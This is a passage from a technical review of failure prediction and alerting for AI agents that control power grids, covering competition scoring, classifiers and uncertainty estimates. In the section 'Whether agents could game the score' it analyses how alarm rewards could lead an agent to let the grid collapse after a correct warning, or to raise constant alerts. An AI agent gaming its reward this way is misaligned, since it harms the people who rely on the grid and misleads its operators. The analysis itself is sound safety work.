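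These values imply a threshold for raising an alert. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails if the line is lost. The average reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 with an alert and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p without one. The reward is higher with an alert when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent maximizing this reward should accept up to six unnecessary alerts for every blackout it correctly predicts.

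Good agents survive most attacks, so this threshold rules out raising an alert all the time. The undated *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that the best version of a later agent survived 150 of 208 one-week scenarios from the competition. If the opponent attacked about once a day, as in 2021, and caused all the blackouts, the agent failed after about 5% of attacks. It would gain from an alert only when the risk of failure was about three times that average, so it has to tell dangerous outages from harmless ones.

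The reward measures only what happens after an attack, so an agent loses no points for an alert on a line that the opponent never attacks. It could keep an alert on the same line for all 2,016 steps of a week, and the reward would count only the few steps at which the line was lost. An agent might therefore score highly and still fill the operator's screen with alerts.

The reward also gives no credit for early notice, because it counts only the alert in the agent's last action before the attack. An alert that first appears five minutes before the line trips earns as much as one that has been in place for three hours, although only the longer notice gives an operator time to strengthen the grid. The 2021 rules scored lead time. The 2023 rules replaced this with information about which outage is dangerous, although an operator needs both.

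### The 2023 results and the winner's method

Artelys reports these final scores:

| Agent | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The assistant score, which measures the alerts, has a weight of 25% in the scoring code from RTE (2023). Operation has a weight of 60%, and limiting the curtailment of wind and solar power has 15%. These weights reproduce the published totals. Artelys gained about three points on the runner-up from the assistant score and won by less than one, so it would have come second without that score.

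An agent can improve its assistant score without improving its alerts, because it also earns points by surviving attacks for which it raised no alert. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* compares three versions of one agent, which survived 135, 149 and 150 scenarios and had assistant scores of 35.1, 42.9 and 44.6. The scores rise with survival, as they would even if the alerts were equally good in all three. Survival is less likely to explain the gap between Artelys and the runner-up, because their operation scores, which include the cost of blackouts, were almost equal. Artelys therefore probably did have the better alerts.

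Like other grid agents, the winning program does nothing until the grid needs relief. Its topology part then proposes switching actions. If none is good enough, an optimiser calculates a redispatch for the current topology and, if that also fails, for the best of the proposed topologies.

The topology part required the most training. Artelys first simulated many of the roughly 75,000 possible switching actions and kept those that worked consistently. It then recorded the best of these actions in many situations, trained a neural network to imitate those choices, and improved the network with reinforcement learning.

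The program won the competition because of its method for timing alerts, but the company's white paper does not explain that method. Other developers therefore cannot tell from the result whether the alerts came from a trained model, a simulation or a well-chosen threshold.

RTE (2023) supplies a public example of the simplest approach, an agent that simulates the loss of each attackable line one step ahead. It ranks the lines by how many overloads their loss would cause and then by the highest resulting loading. It raises alerts for the worst 30%, provided the simulated loading is at least 0.99. Like the 2021 rule with simulated line losses, it does not check whether the overload could be cleared, so it will raise unnecessary alerts for a capable agent.

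### The limits of a simulated operator

Neither competition involves a human operator, and an alarm does not change what happens on the grid. The scores therefore measure whether a warning came at the required time or matched an outage, not whether a person could have used it to keep the power on.

The attention budget is also a crude model of a human operator. Marot and colleagues write that the operator's relationship with the agent should improve after a relevant warning and worsen after an irrelevant one, but in their formula every alarm uses the same amount of the budget, whether or not it is correct and whether it comes on a quiet night or during an emergency. The designers chose the recovery time of 16 hours and the cap of three, and the paper cites no measurements of operators to support these choices.

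An agent cannot raise alarms while its budget is empty. This is useful in a competition because it prevents constant alarms, but it would be dangerous in a control room, where an agent that had raised three false alarms in the morning could not report a real danger in the afternoon. A real system could lower the priority of further warnings or combine them into one message, while still letting the most serious ones through.

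The timing rule has similar problems. An alarm 55 minutes ahead earns the same score as one 15 minutes ahead, although it gives the operator much more time to work on the problem. The organisers limited early alarms because an agent could otherwise warn of trouble all day and eventually be right. But the rule also penalises a late alarm as heavily as no alarm. Ten minutes may be too short for a full study, but an operator could still disconnect some consumers in a controlled way and save the rest of the grid.

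The 2023 organisers also did not test whether alerts remain reliable when the grid behaves differently from the training simulator. In a separate track, they moved agents to a more realistic simulator, but the score there left out the assistant part. Artelys's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74 and recovered to 63.29 after retraining.

### Whether agents could game the score

An agent that both controls the grid and predicts failures can make its predictions come true by letting the grid fail. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the scenarios that the two best agents lost in 2021 and found no sign of it. That is little evidence about other agents, because the winner's alarms followed fixed rules and the runner-up's mostly did, so neither had much opportunity to learn such a strategy. An agent trained by reinforcement learning directly on the alarm score could learn it.

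The 2021 score contains an incentive to let the grid collapse after a correct alarm. Suppose an agent raised an alarm for the right region 35 minutes ago and has no budget left. If the grid collapses now, the alarm score is 100. If the agent keeps going, it receives 100 if the grid survives the week and −200 if the grid fails later without a new alarm. If the probability of survival is *q*, the average alarm score for continuing is 300*q* − 200. Immediate collapse is therefore better by 300(1 − *q*) alarm points, or 90(1 − *q*) points of the total score.

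The operating score, by contrast, favors trying to save the grid, because a blackout lowers it sharply. If surviving the week would raise the operating score by 40 points, an attempt with chance q of success adds 28q points to the total on average. In this example, trying to save the grid gives a higher expected total than letting it collapse only if the chance of success is above 76%. The incentive to let the grid collapse is strongest late in the week, when a collapse before the end lowers the operating score only slightly.

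The 2023 training reward has the same flaw. If the agent has raised an alert and the line trips, it gains 2 points for a blackout and loses 1 if the grid survives. After a blackout, the agent also misses the points it could earn from later attacks and from completing the week, but few of these remain near the end of a scenario. An agent trained on this reward alone could learn to prefer a blackout it has warned about to keeping the grid running.

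Organisers could remove the incentive by making survival always worth more than a failure with a warning. They could also leave control of the grid to the agent and train a separate model to predict its failures, since a model that takes no actions cannot cause the failure it predicts.

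## Training a separate model to recognise coming failure

Training a separate failure predictor requires many examples of failure. No grid company has enough of them, but a simulator can produce thousands. Lehna and colleagues, whose 39,635 failed runs supplied several of the figures above, knew of no earlier attempt to train such a predictor for agents that switch substations.

### From failed runs to training data

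The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent through many scenarios, several times each. The random seed changes from run to run and decides such things as which line the opponent attacks, so the same week can end in survival once and in collapse the next time.
2. Keep the runs that fail, and record the grid's state at fixed times before the end.
3. Add comparison states in which no failure was near.
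4. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets by scenario. Two states from the same week share its weather and demand. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the model could score well by recognising the week.
5. Train a classifier to tell the groups apart, tune it on the validation set and measure it on the test set.

Lehna and colleagues used the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition, with a generation mix for 2050 in which fossil fuels supply 3%. They ran three agents through 1,662 one-week scenarios, with ten seeds each. One agent does nothing. Another, called Senior, switches a substation when the highest line loading reaches 0.95. It also reconnects lines and periodically returns the grid to its starting topology. TopoAgent extends Senior by also acting at loadings between 0.85 and 0.95, when it looks for a better topology for the whole grid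 and moves towards it. The idle agent failed 16,474 times, Senior 11,695 times and TopoAgent 11,466 times.

The researchers took states from one, three and five steps (5, 15 and 25 minutes) before failure, about 31,600 at each distance. They added as many surviving states as all of these combined, bringing the total to 189,563. Each state consists of 4,295 numbers, such as line flows, generator output and the time since each line was last switched.

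### Five clusters of failures

Before training a predictor, Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures into types. They described each failure by 13 numbers that compare the grid just before the failure with its state at the start of the run, including the highest line loading, the number of lines out of service and the number of substations changed. They condensed these into six combinations that keep 85% of the variation, then used k-means clustering, which assigns each failure to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. Five centres fitted the data best.

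| Cluster | Idle agent | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The idle agent mostly fails through the textbook cascade, in which overloaded lines trip one after another. In the disconnected-lines cluster, an average of 3.9 lines are out one step (five minutes) before failure, and the highest loading averages 1.43. The active agents prevent most of these cascades. Most of their failures are in the changed-topology cluster, where an average of 5.5 substations differ from the starting topology one step before failure. On average, less than one line is out and the highest loading is only 1.03, so an operator watching line loadings would see little wrong at that point.

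The clusters cannot show that the agents' switching caused the grid failures, because an agent that has dealt with congestion for a day will have changed many substations whether or not the changes helped. The same cluster also contains 1,573 failures of the idle agent, which never switches a substation, so the cluster's name does not describe every member.

The small generation cluster may partly reflect how the researchers measured change. All scenarios start at night, when solar plants produce almost nothing, and the typical failure in this cluster comes half a day later. Ordinary midday output then looks like an enormous increase over the starting value.

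### How well the classifier did

The classifier had to put each state into one of four classes: survival, or failure in one, three or five steps. Lehna and colleagues compared five models. Three combine many decision trees (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM), and two are neural networks (CEM and GANDALF). A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain line has been overloaded for more than two steps. LightGBM, the best of the five, uses gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, training each one to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

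| Model | Accuracy, four classes | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy, survival or failure | The same on separate validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 82% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| CEM | 79% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| GANDALF | 79% | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Random forest | 73% | 62% | 82% | 82% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of states classified correctly in each class, averaged over the four classes. Together with the ordinary accuracy, it shows where LightGBM made its errors. Let *s* be the share of surviving states that it classified correctly, and *f* the average share for the three failure classes. If half of the test set consists of surviving states, as in the data as a whole, then

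0.5s + 0.5f = 0.82

0.25s + 0.75f = 0.76

which gives s = 0.94 and f = 0.70. The accuracy of 87% for survival against failure then implies that the model recognised about 80% of the states before a failure as dangerous, though it put some of them at the wrong distance. It raised a false alarm on about 6% of the surviving states.

The separate validation data came from scenarios that RTE had kept for the competition. Accuracy on them stayed at 87%, so the model had evidently not just memorised the training weeks. These data come from the same competition and the same 118-substation grid as the training data, although Lehna and colleagues call them out-of-distribution, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on another grid.

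### Why 87% overstates what an operator would get

Half the states in the data precede a failure, but nearly all states in operation are safe, so even a 6% false-alarm rate could produce far more false warnings than correct ones. The states not followed by a failure also came from heavily loaded moments, which makes the test harder than using states from quiet nights. However, this selection means the sample does not match the ordinary mix of states, and because the paper does not say how high the loading had to be, the sample does not match a stated alarm condition either.

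The model was most accurate closest to failure. For states five minutes before failure, it gave the correct class an average probability of 81%. For states 25 minutes before failure, it still gave survival an average probability of 38%. The paper's text describes the 38% as the share of these states that the model classed as surviving, but the figure it refers to shows average probabilities. Even 25 minutes is less than the 35 minutes assumed in the 2021 competition.

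Part of the difficulty comes from the 4,057 unavoidable failures that followed the loss of line 93, between substations 21 and 22. The grid collapsed so quickly that the line was still in service 15 and 25 minutes before the failure, so a wrong prediction at those moments does not mean that the model is bad at recognising an agent in difficulty. These cases made up 8% of the idle agent's failures, but 11% of Senior's and 12% of TopoAgent's, because the active agents prevented many other failures.

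In 1,632 failures, the grid was in its original topology one step before the collapse. The idle agent accounted for only 169 of these. The active agents may have been in that topology more often when an attack came, because they keep returning to it, or some of their own actions may have caused the collapse. A predictor that receives only the state of the grid cannot predict a bad action the agent is about to take.

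A classifier can also score well by recognising difficult weeks, even if it cannot tell when the agent is doing badly in one of them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measures, for software agents, how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when it has to separate successful from failed runs of the same task. Lehna and colleagues ran each agent through each week ten times, which would allow a similar test, but they report results only for all weeks together.

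### What the classifier relied on

Lehna and colleagues ranked the 4,295 inputs by how much each improved LightGBM's decisions. Of the 30 most important, 16 recorded how long a particular line had been overloaded. The highest-ranked generator input came tenth and the highest-ranked demand input came 27th. The researchers suggest that stability depends more on variable wind and solar output than on demand.

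The paper does not compare the model with a simple rule, such as warning whenever any line has been overloaded for two steps. Given the importance of overload time, it is unclear how much the model adds to such a rule. The rule would probably do worse than the model in the changed-topology cluster, where overloads are mild, so a trained predictor could be most useful there.

The hour of the day, the minute of the hour and the number of steps since the start of the run also ranked high. The hour makes sense because demand follows a daily pattern. The step count has no equivalent in a control room, where the grid does not restart every week, and the minute has no obvious physical relevance. The model may have learned patterns specific to the simulator, such as when it schedules events. A developer could check this by removing the minute and the step count and training the model again.

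Other important inputs come from specific places, including the line between substations 68 and 76, which connects two parts of the grid, and an area where the opponent can attack five lines. These are weak points of this particular grid, so the model would need new training data for a different grid.

### When the agent changes

The identity of the running agent ranked 17th among the predictor's inputs. It matters because the same state can be safe with one agent and lead to failure with another. Improving an agent therefore makes the predictor's training data out of date.

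In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) found a fault in how agents like those Lehna and colleagues studied sent their actions to the simulator. When a line was out of service, the simulator rejected switching actions at the substations at both ends of it, because each action also tried to assign the missing line to a busbar. Correcting the fault raised the typical survival time of the Senior agent from 1,160 to 1,468 steps out of 2,016, and that of TopoAgent from 1,436 to 1,494. Lehna and colleagues used the uncorrected agents, so some of the failures they recorded probably happened because the agent could not act next to a disconnected line. A predictor trained on those failures would learn to expect a problem that has since been fixed.

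Hassouna and colleagues also built a new agent that survives longer still, typically 1,566 steps. Before acting, it simulates the loss of each line except line 93. Leaving that line out is reasonable for choosing actions, but an operator would want to know when losing line 93 would black out the area.

### Predictors that use the structure of the grid

LightGBM treats the state as a list of 4,295 separate numbers, with no information about which line connects to which substation. Lehna and colleagues suggested graph neural networks as the next step. In such a network, each piece of equipment *u* has a vector of numbers *h* that describes it. Each layer of the network updates this vector using those of its neighbours *v*:

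h′(u) = σ( W₁ h(u) + W₂ Σ h(v) + b )

Training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and b, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After one layer, a line's vector contains information about the equipment next to it, and after eight layers it contains information from up to eight connections away. When a line trips, its connections change, but the same weights still apply.

The best evidence that graph networks help comes from a related task, choosing actions. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* describes networks trained to copy an expert program on a grid of 14 substations. On types of line outage that had occurred in training, an ordinary neural network chose the expert's action in 77% of cases and two graph networks did so in 73% and 79%. On other line outages, the ordinary network fell to 35%, while the graph networks reached 61% and 65%. A graph network trained on those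 outages reached 81%, so using the grid's structure made up for only part of the missing training data. A failure predictor could benefit in the same way, since the states it most needs to judge often follow outages that were not in its training data.

It is still unclear whether this happens in practice. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the AI4REALNET project up to September 2025, lists graph networks for "improved failure prediction" among the project's advances but gives no figures. Hassouna's published code, *failure_prediction*, contains only the five models from the original study. The project's later predictor, by ainetus, instead adds uncertainty estimates and simulated line outages.

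Graph networks are more common in work on cascading failures, where no agent is involved. *PowerGraph* (2024) provides a public data set for training them to recognise whether an outage will leave any demand unserved, and suggests using such models as early-warning systems. *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) presents a model that also predicts which lines will trip and how much demand will go unserved. It labels a state unsafe if more than 5% of demand goes unserved. Such models do not account for what an agent would do after the outage.

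### Predicting the result of each action

Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, give their model a proposed action as well as the state of the grid. The model predicts line loadings, line trips and the risk of game over for the next five steps.

To create the training data, they disconnected one or two lines on a 14-substation grid and saved the resulting state. They then replayed this state with different first actions: doing nothing, redispatching generators or reconnecting a line. Demand, weather and the initial outage were identical in every replay, and they took no action after the first, so any difference in the results came from that action. They did this for 2,860 states, averaging eight replays per state, for a total of 22,880. As in the earlier study, they did not split data from the same run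 between sets.

The model is a graph network with substations as nodes and power lines as connections. It predicts one step ahead, uses that prediction as the new state, and repeats this for five steps. The average error in line loading grew slowly, from 0.030 after one step to 0.037 after five, although errors can build up quickly when a model reuses its own predictions.

Given two redispatch actions with measurably different effects, the model identified the better one 81% of the time. It ranked the best of all the available actions first in 68% of cases and among the top three in 88%. When Liu and Tian swapped the action inputs at random, its accuracy on redispatch pairs fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. The predictions therefore depend on the proposed action as well as on how stressed the grid is.

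Liu and Tian then used the model to control the grid, choosing a new action at every step. In 90 test runs, the grid failed 48 times when nobody acted and 11 times under the model's control. It failed 10 times under a planner that tried the same actions in the real simulator. Five of the failures occurred during the initial outage, before any controller could act. The model caused no failures in the 42 runs that the grid survived without action.

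These results show that the model is good at choosing actions, but not that it can reliably warn of failures. In one example, it correctly chose to reconnect line 17 but predicted that the highest loading would still reach 1.73, when it actually stayed at 0.87. An operator warned on the basis of that forecast would have wrongly expected a severe overload even after the best available action. Liu and Tian do not report how many failures the model's risk forecasts detected or how many false alarms they produced.

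The model predicts the failure of the grid after one action, and Lehna and colleagues' classifier predicts its failure while an agent stays in charge. If *s* is the state and *a* the proposed action, the two estimate

Liu and Tian: P(failure | s, a now, then no action)

Lehna and colleagues: P(failure | s, the agent keeps acting)

The difference matters whenever saving the grid takes several actions. In another of Liu and Tian's examples, the controller reconnected two lines and then redispatched generators. In such a case, a forecast that assumes no action after the first can predict failure even though the agent would save the grid.

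The test was also easier because no new outage occurred after the initial one, so the model did not have to handle the sudden attacks that limited the earlier classifier. The available actions did not include splitting substations, which most agents described here mainly rely on. Liu and Tian leave larger grids, more kinds of action and unfamiliar conditions to future work.

Combining the two approaches could detect both a grid already in trouble and a harmful action the agent is about to take. *ReAP* (2026) does this for robots by pairing a detector of current failure with a predictor of each action's risk. To make Liu and Tian's model predict agent failure, developers would have to let the agent keep acting after the first action in each replay. They would then need new replays whenever the agent changed.

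## Adding uncertainty estimates and simulated line outages

A classifier that receives only the current state of the grid cannot predict a random line outage, and its output does not show when a grid state is unlike its training data. To address both problems, the failure-forecast software from the AI4REALNET project simulates outages of important lines that are still in service and gives the predictor two uncertainty measures as extra inputs.

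Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the system itself, such as gusts of wind, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and is high in situations unlike the training data. An operator can leave more spare capacity on the lines when the wind is hard to predict, but should rely less on the agent when it is in an unfamiliar situation, even on a calm day.

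*Building smarter grids with AI* (Bessa, February 2025) still presented the classifier by Lehna and colleagues as the project's approach to predicting failures.

### From a forecast to a risk for each line

The developers at ainetus built the software to predict the failures of one pre-trained agent, CurriculumAgent, on the 36-substation grid from the 2021 competition. A gradient-boosting model, the same type as LightGBM, first forecasts how much power each consumer will draw and each generator will produce 12 steps (one hour) later. It forecasts both active power, which does the useful work, and reactive power, which supports the voltage but also takes up capacity on the lines.

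The next step estimates how far the forecast may be off. The software compares past forecasts with what happened, squares the errors, and trains a second model to predict the squared error from the conditions at the time. Suppose the forecast for a wind farm was 100 MW on four similar occasions, and the actual output was 88, 109, 95 and 114 MW. The squared errors are 144, 81, 25 and 196. Their average is about 112, and the square root of that gives a typical error of about 11 MW.

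The software treats this average as aleatoric uncertainty, but it also contains some of the other kind. For a forecast ŷ of a quantity y in given conditions,

E[(y − ŷ)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − ŷ)²

The first term is real randomness, and the second is the forecaster's systematic error, which better training could reduce. If the forecaster has memorised its training data, however, its errors on those data are too small, so the second model should learn from errors on data that the forecaster did not train on.

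A third model, the evidential network described below, estimates how unfamiliar the current state is. The software then enters the forecast into a grid model, computes the flows an hour ahead, disconnects one critical line, and records whether the grid has failed one hour after the disconnection. Repeating this for many states and lines produces the labelled examples.

Finally, a classifier learns to predict the recorded outcome from indicators of the grid's present state, the two uncertainty estimates and the identity of the disconnected line. It outputs 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. Once trained, it can estimate the risk in a new state without simulating any disconnection.

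The ainetus documentation does not specify whether the agent acts during the hour after the disconnection. If it does not, the classifier learns only which outages an unattended grid cannot survive, and it will raise false alarms for a capable agent, as the rule with simulated line losses did in 2021.

The software also simulates only the average forecast. Suppose this forecast puts the loading of a line at 0.95 after an outage. If the errors in this loading are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance of an overload is about 5%. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the chance is 31%. The simulation gives 0.95 in both cases. The classifier receives the forecast variance as a separate input and has to learn its effect from examples.

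A more direct approach is to include the uncertainty in the alarm itself. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) does this for overloaded transformers in low-voltage grids. The method forecasts the load with both kinds of uncertainty, uses a statistical bound to calculate how significant a predicted overload is, and evaluates how robust the alarm is to forecast errors. The alarms are about equipment, not agents, but an operator could use the same information about an agent's predicted failure.

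### How an evidential network measures unfamiliarity

An ordinary neural network that chooses among actions gives each one a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. They show how the network ranks the actions, but not whether it has any basis for the ranking. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image recognition, in which a standard network classified a pelican as a jeweller's loupe with 87% confidence and a pug as a swing with 95% confidence.

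An evidential network instead produces one positive number αᵢ for each of the K possible actions. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. In the usual formulation, αᵢ = 1 + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the amount of evidence that the network has found for action i. The expected probability of an action and the network's overall ignorance, u, are then

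pᵢ = αᵢ / Σα

u = K / Σα

With no evidence, every αᵢ is 1 and u = 1. As evidence accumulates, u falls towards 0. The table shows this for an agent with 100 actions.

| Evidence | Σα | u | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1% (all actions equal) |
| 300 units, 3 for each action | 400 | 0.25 | 1% (all actions equal) |
| 300 units, 150 for each of two actions | 400 | 0.25 | 38% (two actions equal) |
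| 300 units, all for one action | 400 | 0.25 | 75% |

An ordinary network would give the same output in the first two rows. Only u shows whether the network has learned nothing about the state, as in the first row, or has learned that the expert chooses every action about equally often in such states, as in the second.

u depends on both the evidence and the number of actions, K. The total evidence equals K(1 − u)/u. The example rules from ainetus use a threshold of about 0.79, which corresponds to 27 units of evidence for an agent with 100 actions and 266 units for one with 1,000. Developers therefore have to set the threshold again if they change the number of actions.

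### Why a copy's ignorance is an imperfect guide

The evidential network is separate from the agent. According to ainetus, developers train it to reproduce an expert agent's choices, a technique called distillation. The resulting u measures how much evidence the network has about what the expert would do, not whether the action would work.

Suppose the agent always splits a certain substation when a nearby line is overloaded, and this makes the overload worse. If the copy's training data contain many such cases, the copy will have plenty of evidence for predicting the split, so u will be low even though the agent will fail. The value of u can also be high in a situation the agent can handle, if the agent practised it thousands of times in training but it hardly appears in the copy's training data.

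The classifier can correct some of this because it trains on outcomes. If states with low u often end in failure, it can learn to give u little weight. Developers could also test the copy directly by measuring how often it chooses the same action as the agent and whether u rises before the agent fails. The software's documentation includes neither result.

Manchingal and colleagues cite studies in which many of the training formulas for evidential networks fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty as the amount of data grows. This is a serious objection, because epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure a lack of knowledge, which more data should reduce. A grid developer could test for the problem by training the copy on a tenth of the data and then on all of it. If u stays the same in states that have become common, it is not measuring a lack of knowledge.

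Another criticism is that some evidential methods need examples of unfamiliar data during training. A developer can supply examples of unusual weather or double line outages, but the most dangerous states may be ones nobody thought to include. Manchingal and colleagues also object that evidential methods are slow to run, but speed matters less for a predictor that evaluates one state every five minutes.

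These critics promote a competing family of methods, and their main comparison, which uses small images, does not include an evidential network. Their objections are still good reasons to test u on grid data before relying on it.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

The most common alternative is an ensemble, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task. The networks learn similar answers for familiar states, but their answers can differ in unfamiliar states because the training data doesn't constrain them there. The spread of their answers therefore indicates epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles estimate uncertainty well, but note that the computation needed to train and run them grows in proportion to the number of networks.

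Ensembles are particularly hard to use with agents that switch substations, because several actions may relieve the same overload equally well. If three networks choose one good action and two choose another, they disagree even though none of them is wrong. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) find the most similar familiar situation, subtract the networks' disagreement there from their disagreement in the present situation, and treat only the excess as a sign of unfamiliarity.

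The method was developed in a simple grid of squares, where the most similar situation is easy to find. This is harder in a power grid because its state consists of thousands of numbers, and with so many dimensions most states lie at similar distances from one another. A developer can avoid the difficulty by having the ensemble predict the result of an action instead of choosing one. Two equally good actions lead to equally good results, so a tie between them does not make the networks' predictions disagree.

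Conformal prediction instead adds a margin of error, with a guarantee, to the output of any existing model. The developer collects n cases that the model did not train on, calculates the model's error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate δ, the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 999 cases and δ = 10%, this is the 900th smallest error. If that error is 0.06 and the model predicts a line loading of 0.93, the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.99.

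On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the true value, provided new cases come from the same distribution as the 999. This guarantee covers all days taken together, so if storms occur on 5% of days, the intervals could be wrong on every stormy day without violating it. Developers can instead calibrate separately for each group of cases, which is a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction. *A Grid-Aware Spatio-Temporal Framework for Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Mondrian Conformal Calibration* applies this to forecasts of electricity demand, where ordinary uncertainty estimates are often unreliable at particular places and time horizons.

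Conformal prediction would therefore suit the forecasting stage of the ainetus software, and Katz and colleagues have shown how to apply it to the failure warning itself. It is less suitable for detecting unfamiliar states, because its guarantee no longer holds for them. Manchingal and colleagues likewise consider it mainly a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, however, lists both evidential networks and conformal prediction under the AI4REALNET project's work on epistemic uncertainty, though the ainetus software uses only the evidential network.

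### Unfamiliar states and bad outcomes in a distribution network

An unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous. The best evidence on this point comes from *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, September 2026), which studies the lower-voltage networks that carry power to homes and businesses. Its agent sets the output of generators, batteries and other equipment once an hour, but does not switch substations.

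The agent includes an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate how good the future will be after a given action. Each critic predicts a whole distribution of possible returns (total future rewards) instead of a single number. Zhang also runs each critic several times with some of its connections randomly switched off, which gives B predicted distributions P₁ to P_B. The two kinds of uncertainty are

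aleatoric = (1/B) Σ Var(P_b)

epistemic = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²

Here P* is a kind of average of all the distributions, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. If every critic predicts the same distribution, with an average return of −20 and a standard deviation of 5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 25 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If half the critics predict an average of −15 and half predict −25, with the same standard deviation and shape, the aleatoric uncertainty is still 25 but the epistemic uncertainty rises to 25.

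Zhang tested the method on a European low-voltage network with 907 connection points and 905 lines. The unfamiliar conditions included sensor noise, false data from an attacker, sudden surges in demand, failures of solar output, and real consumption records from London households. The table compares the ensemble with four standard measures of how far a state lies from the training data. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks an unfamiliar case above a familiar one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm column gives the share of familiar cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each score and how much worse the agent did than a reference controller.

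| Score | AUROC | False alarms | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The ensemble was hardly better than the simpler measures at recognising unfamiliar conditions, and that result used 11 critics. With five, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.8%, worse than three of the four alternatives. But the ensemble was far better at identifying the conditions in which the agent did badly, while the simpler measures were almost useless for this. This is probably because the simpler measures respond to every difference from the training data, including harmless ones, whereas the critics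 disagree mainly about differences that affect the result.

Choosing an uncertainty measure by how well it detects unusual data is risky. The evidential copy in the ainetus software estimates which action the expert would choose, not what the action would lead to, so it could recognise unfamiliar states reliably and still predict failures poorly.

Zhang also used the ensemble to decide when to take control away from the agent. If the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the action instead. To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the agent did much worse than the reference controller and chose a value that would miss only a given share of them.

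With a permitted share of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess limit violations and 90.7% of the lost reward in the critical situations. With a permitted share of 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess violations. Handing over the same number of episodes at random would have removed roughly 76% of the excess violations in the first case and 62% in the second. The uncertainty estimate clearly helped, but much of the improvement came from using the agent less.

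Unlike an optimiser, a human operator could not take over in most episodes. The tests focused on abnormal conditions, so handovers would presumably be rarer on ordinary days. Zhang did not measure how long before a violation the uncertainty rose, which an operator would also need to know.

### Rules that language models write

The classifier in the ainetus software produces predictions without reasons. To make the predictions readable, the developers use two language models. One writes a rule for a particular line as a short Python function, with thresholds for quantities such as the highest line loading and u. The other criticises the rule based on its false alarms and missed failures, to guide the next version. The software repeats this for each critical line at several temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a language model's output, and stores the best rule for each line.

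Some of the many rules will fit the evaluation data by luck, so developers should test the final rule on scenarios they did not use in the search.

A conventional program then turns each rule into an English sentence. It splits the rule's Python code into conditions, replaces each one with a standard phrase, and joins the phrases with "while", "and" or "or if". This step uses no language model, so the same rule always produces the same sentence.

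The software's documentation gives an example of a rule and its translation, but the two do not match. They compare as follows in the May 2026 version.

| Condition | Python rule | English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First route to a warning | Line loading ≥ 0.65 | Line loading ≥ 0.65 |
| | u ≥ 0.7891 | u ≤ 0.79 |
| | Generation uncertainty ≤ 0.3434 | Generation uncertainty ≤ 0.34 |
| Second route to a warning | Line loading < 0.65 | (missing) |
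| | Forecast reactive load ≥ 155.5429 | Forecast reactive load ≥ 155.54 |
| | Generation uncertainty ≤ 0.3434 | Generation uncertainty ≤ 0.34 |

The sentence reverses the condition on u. An operator who relied on it would think the agent is likely to fail when the situation is familiar. The missing condition also matters. For a state with a line loading of 0.80, u of 0.50, a forecast reactive load of 160 and a generation uncertainty of 0.20, the Python rule predicts no failure, but the sentence predicts one by both routes.

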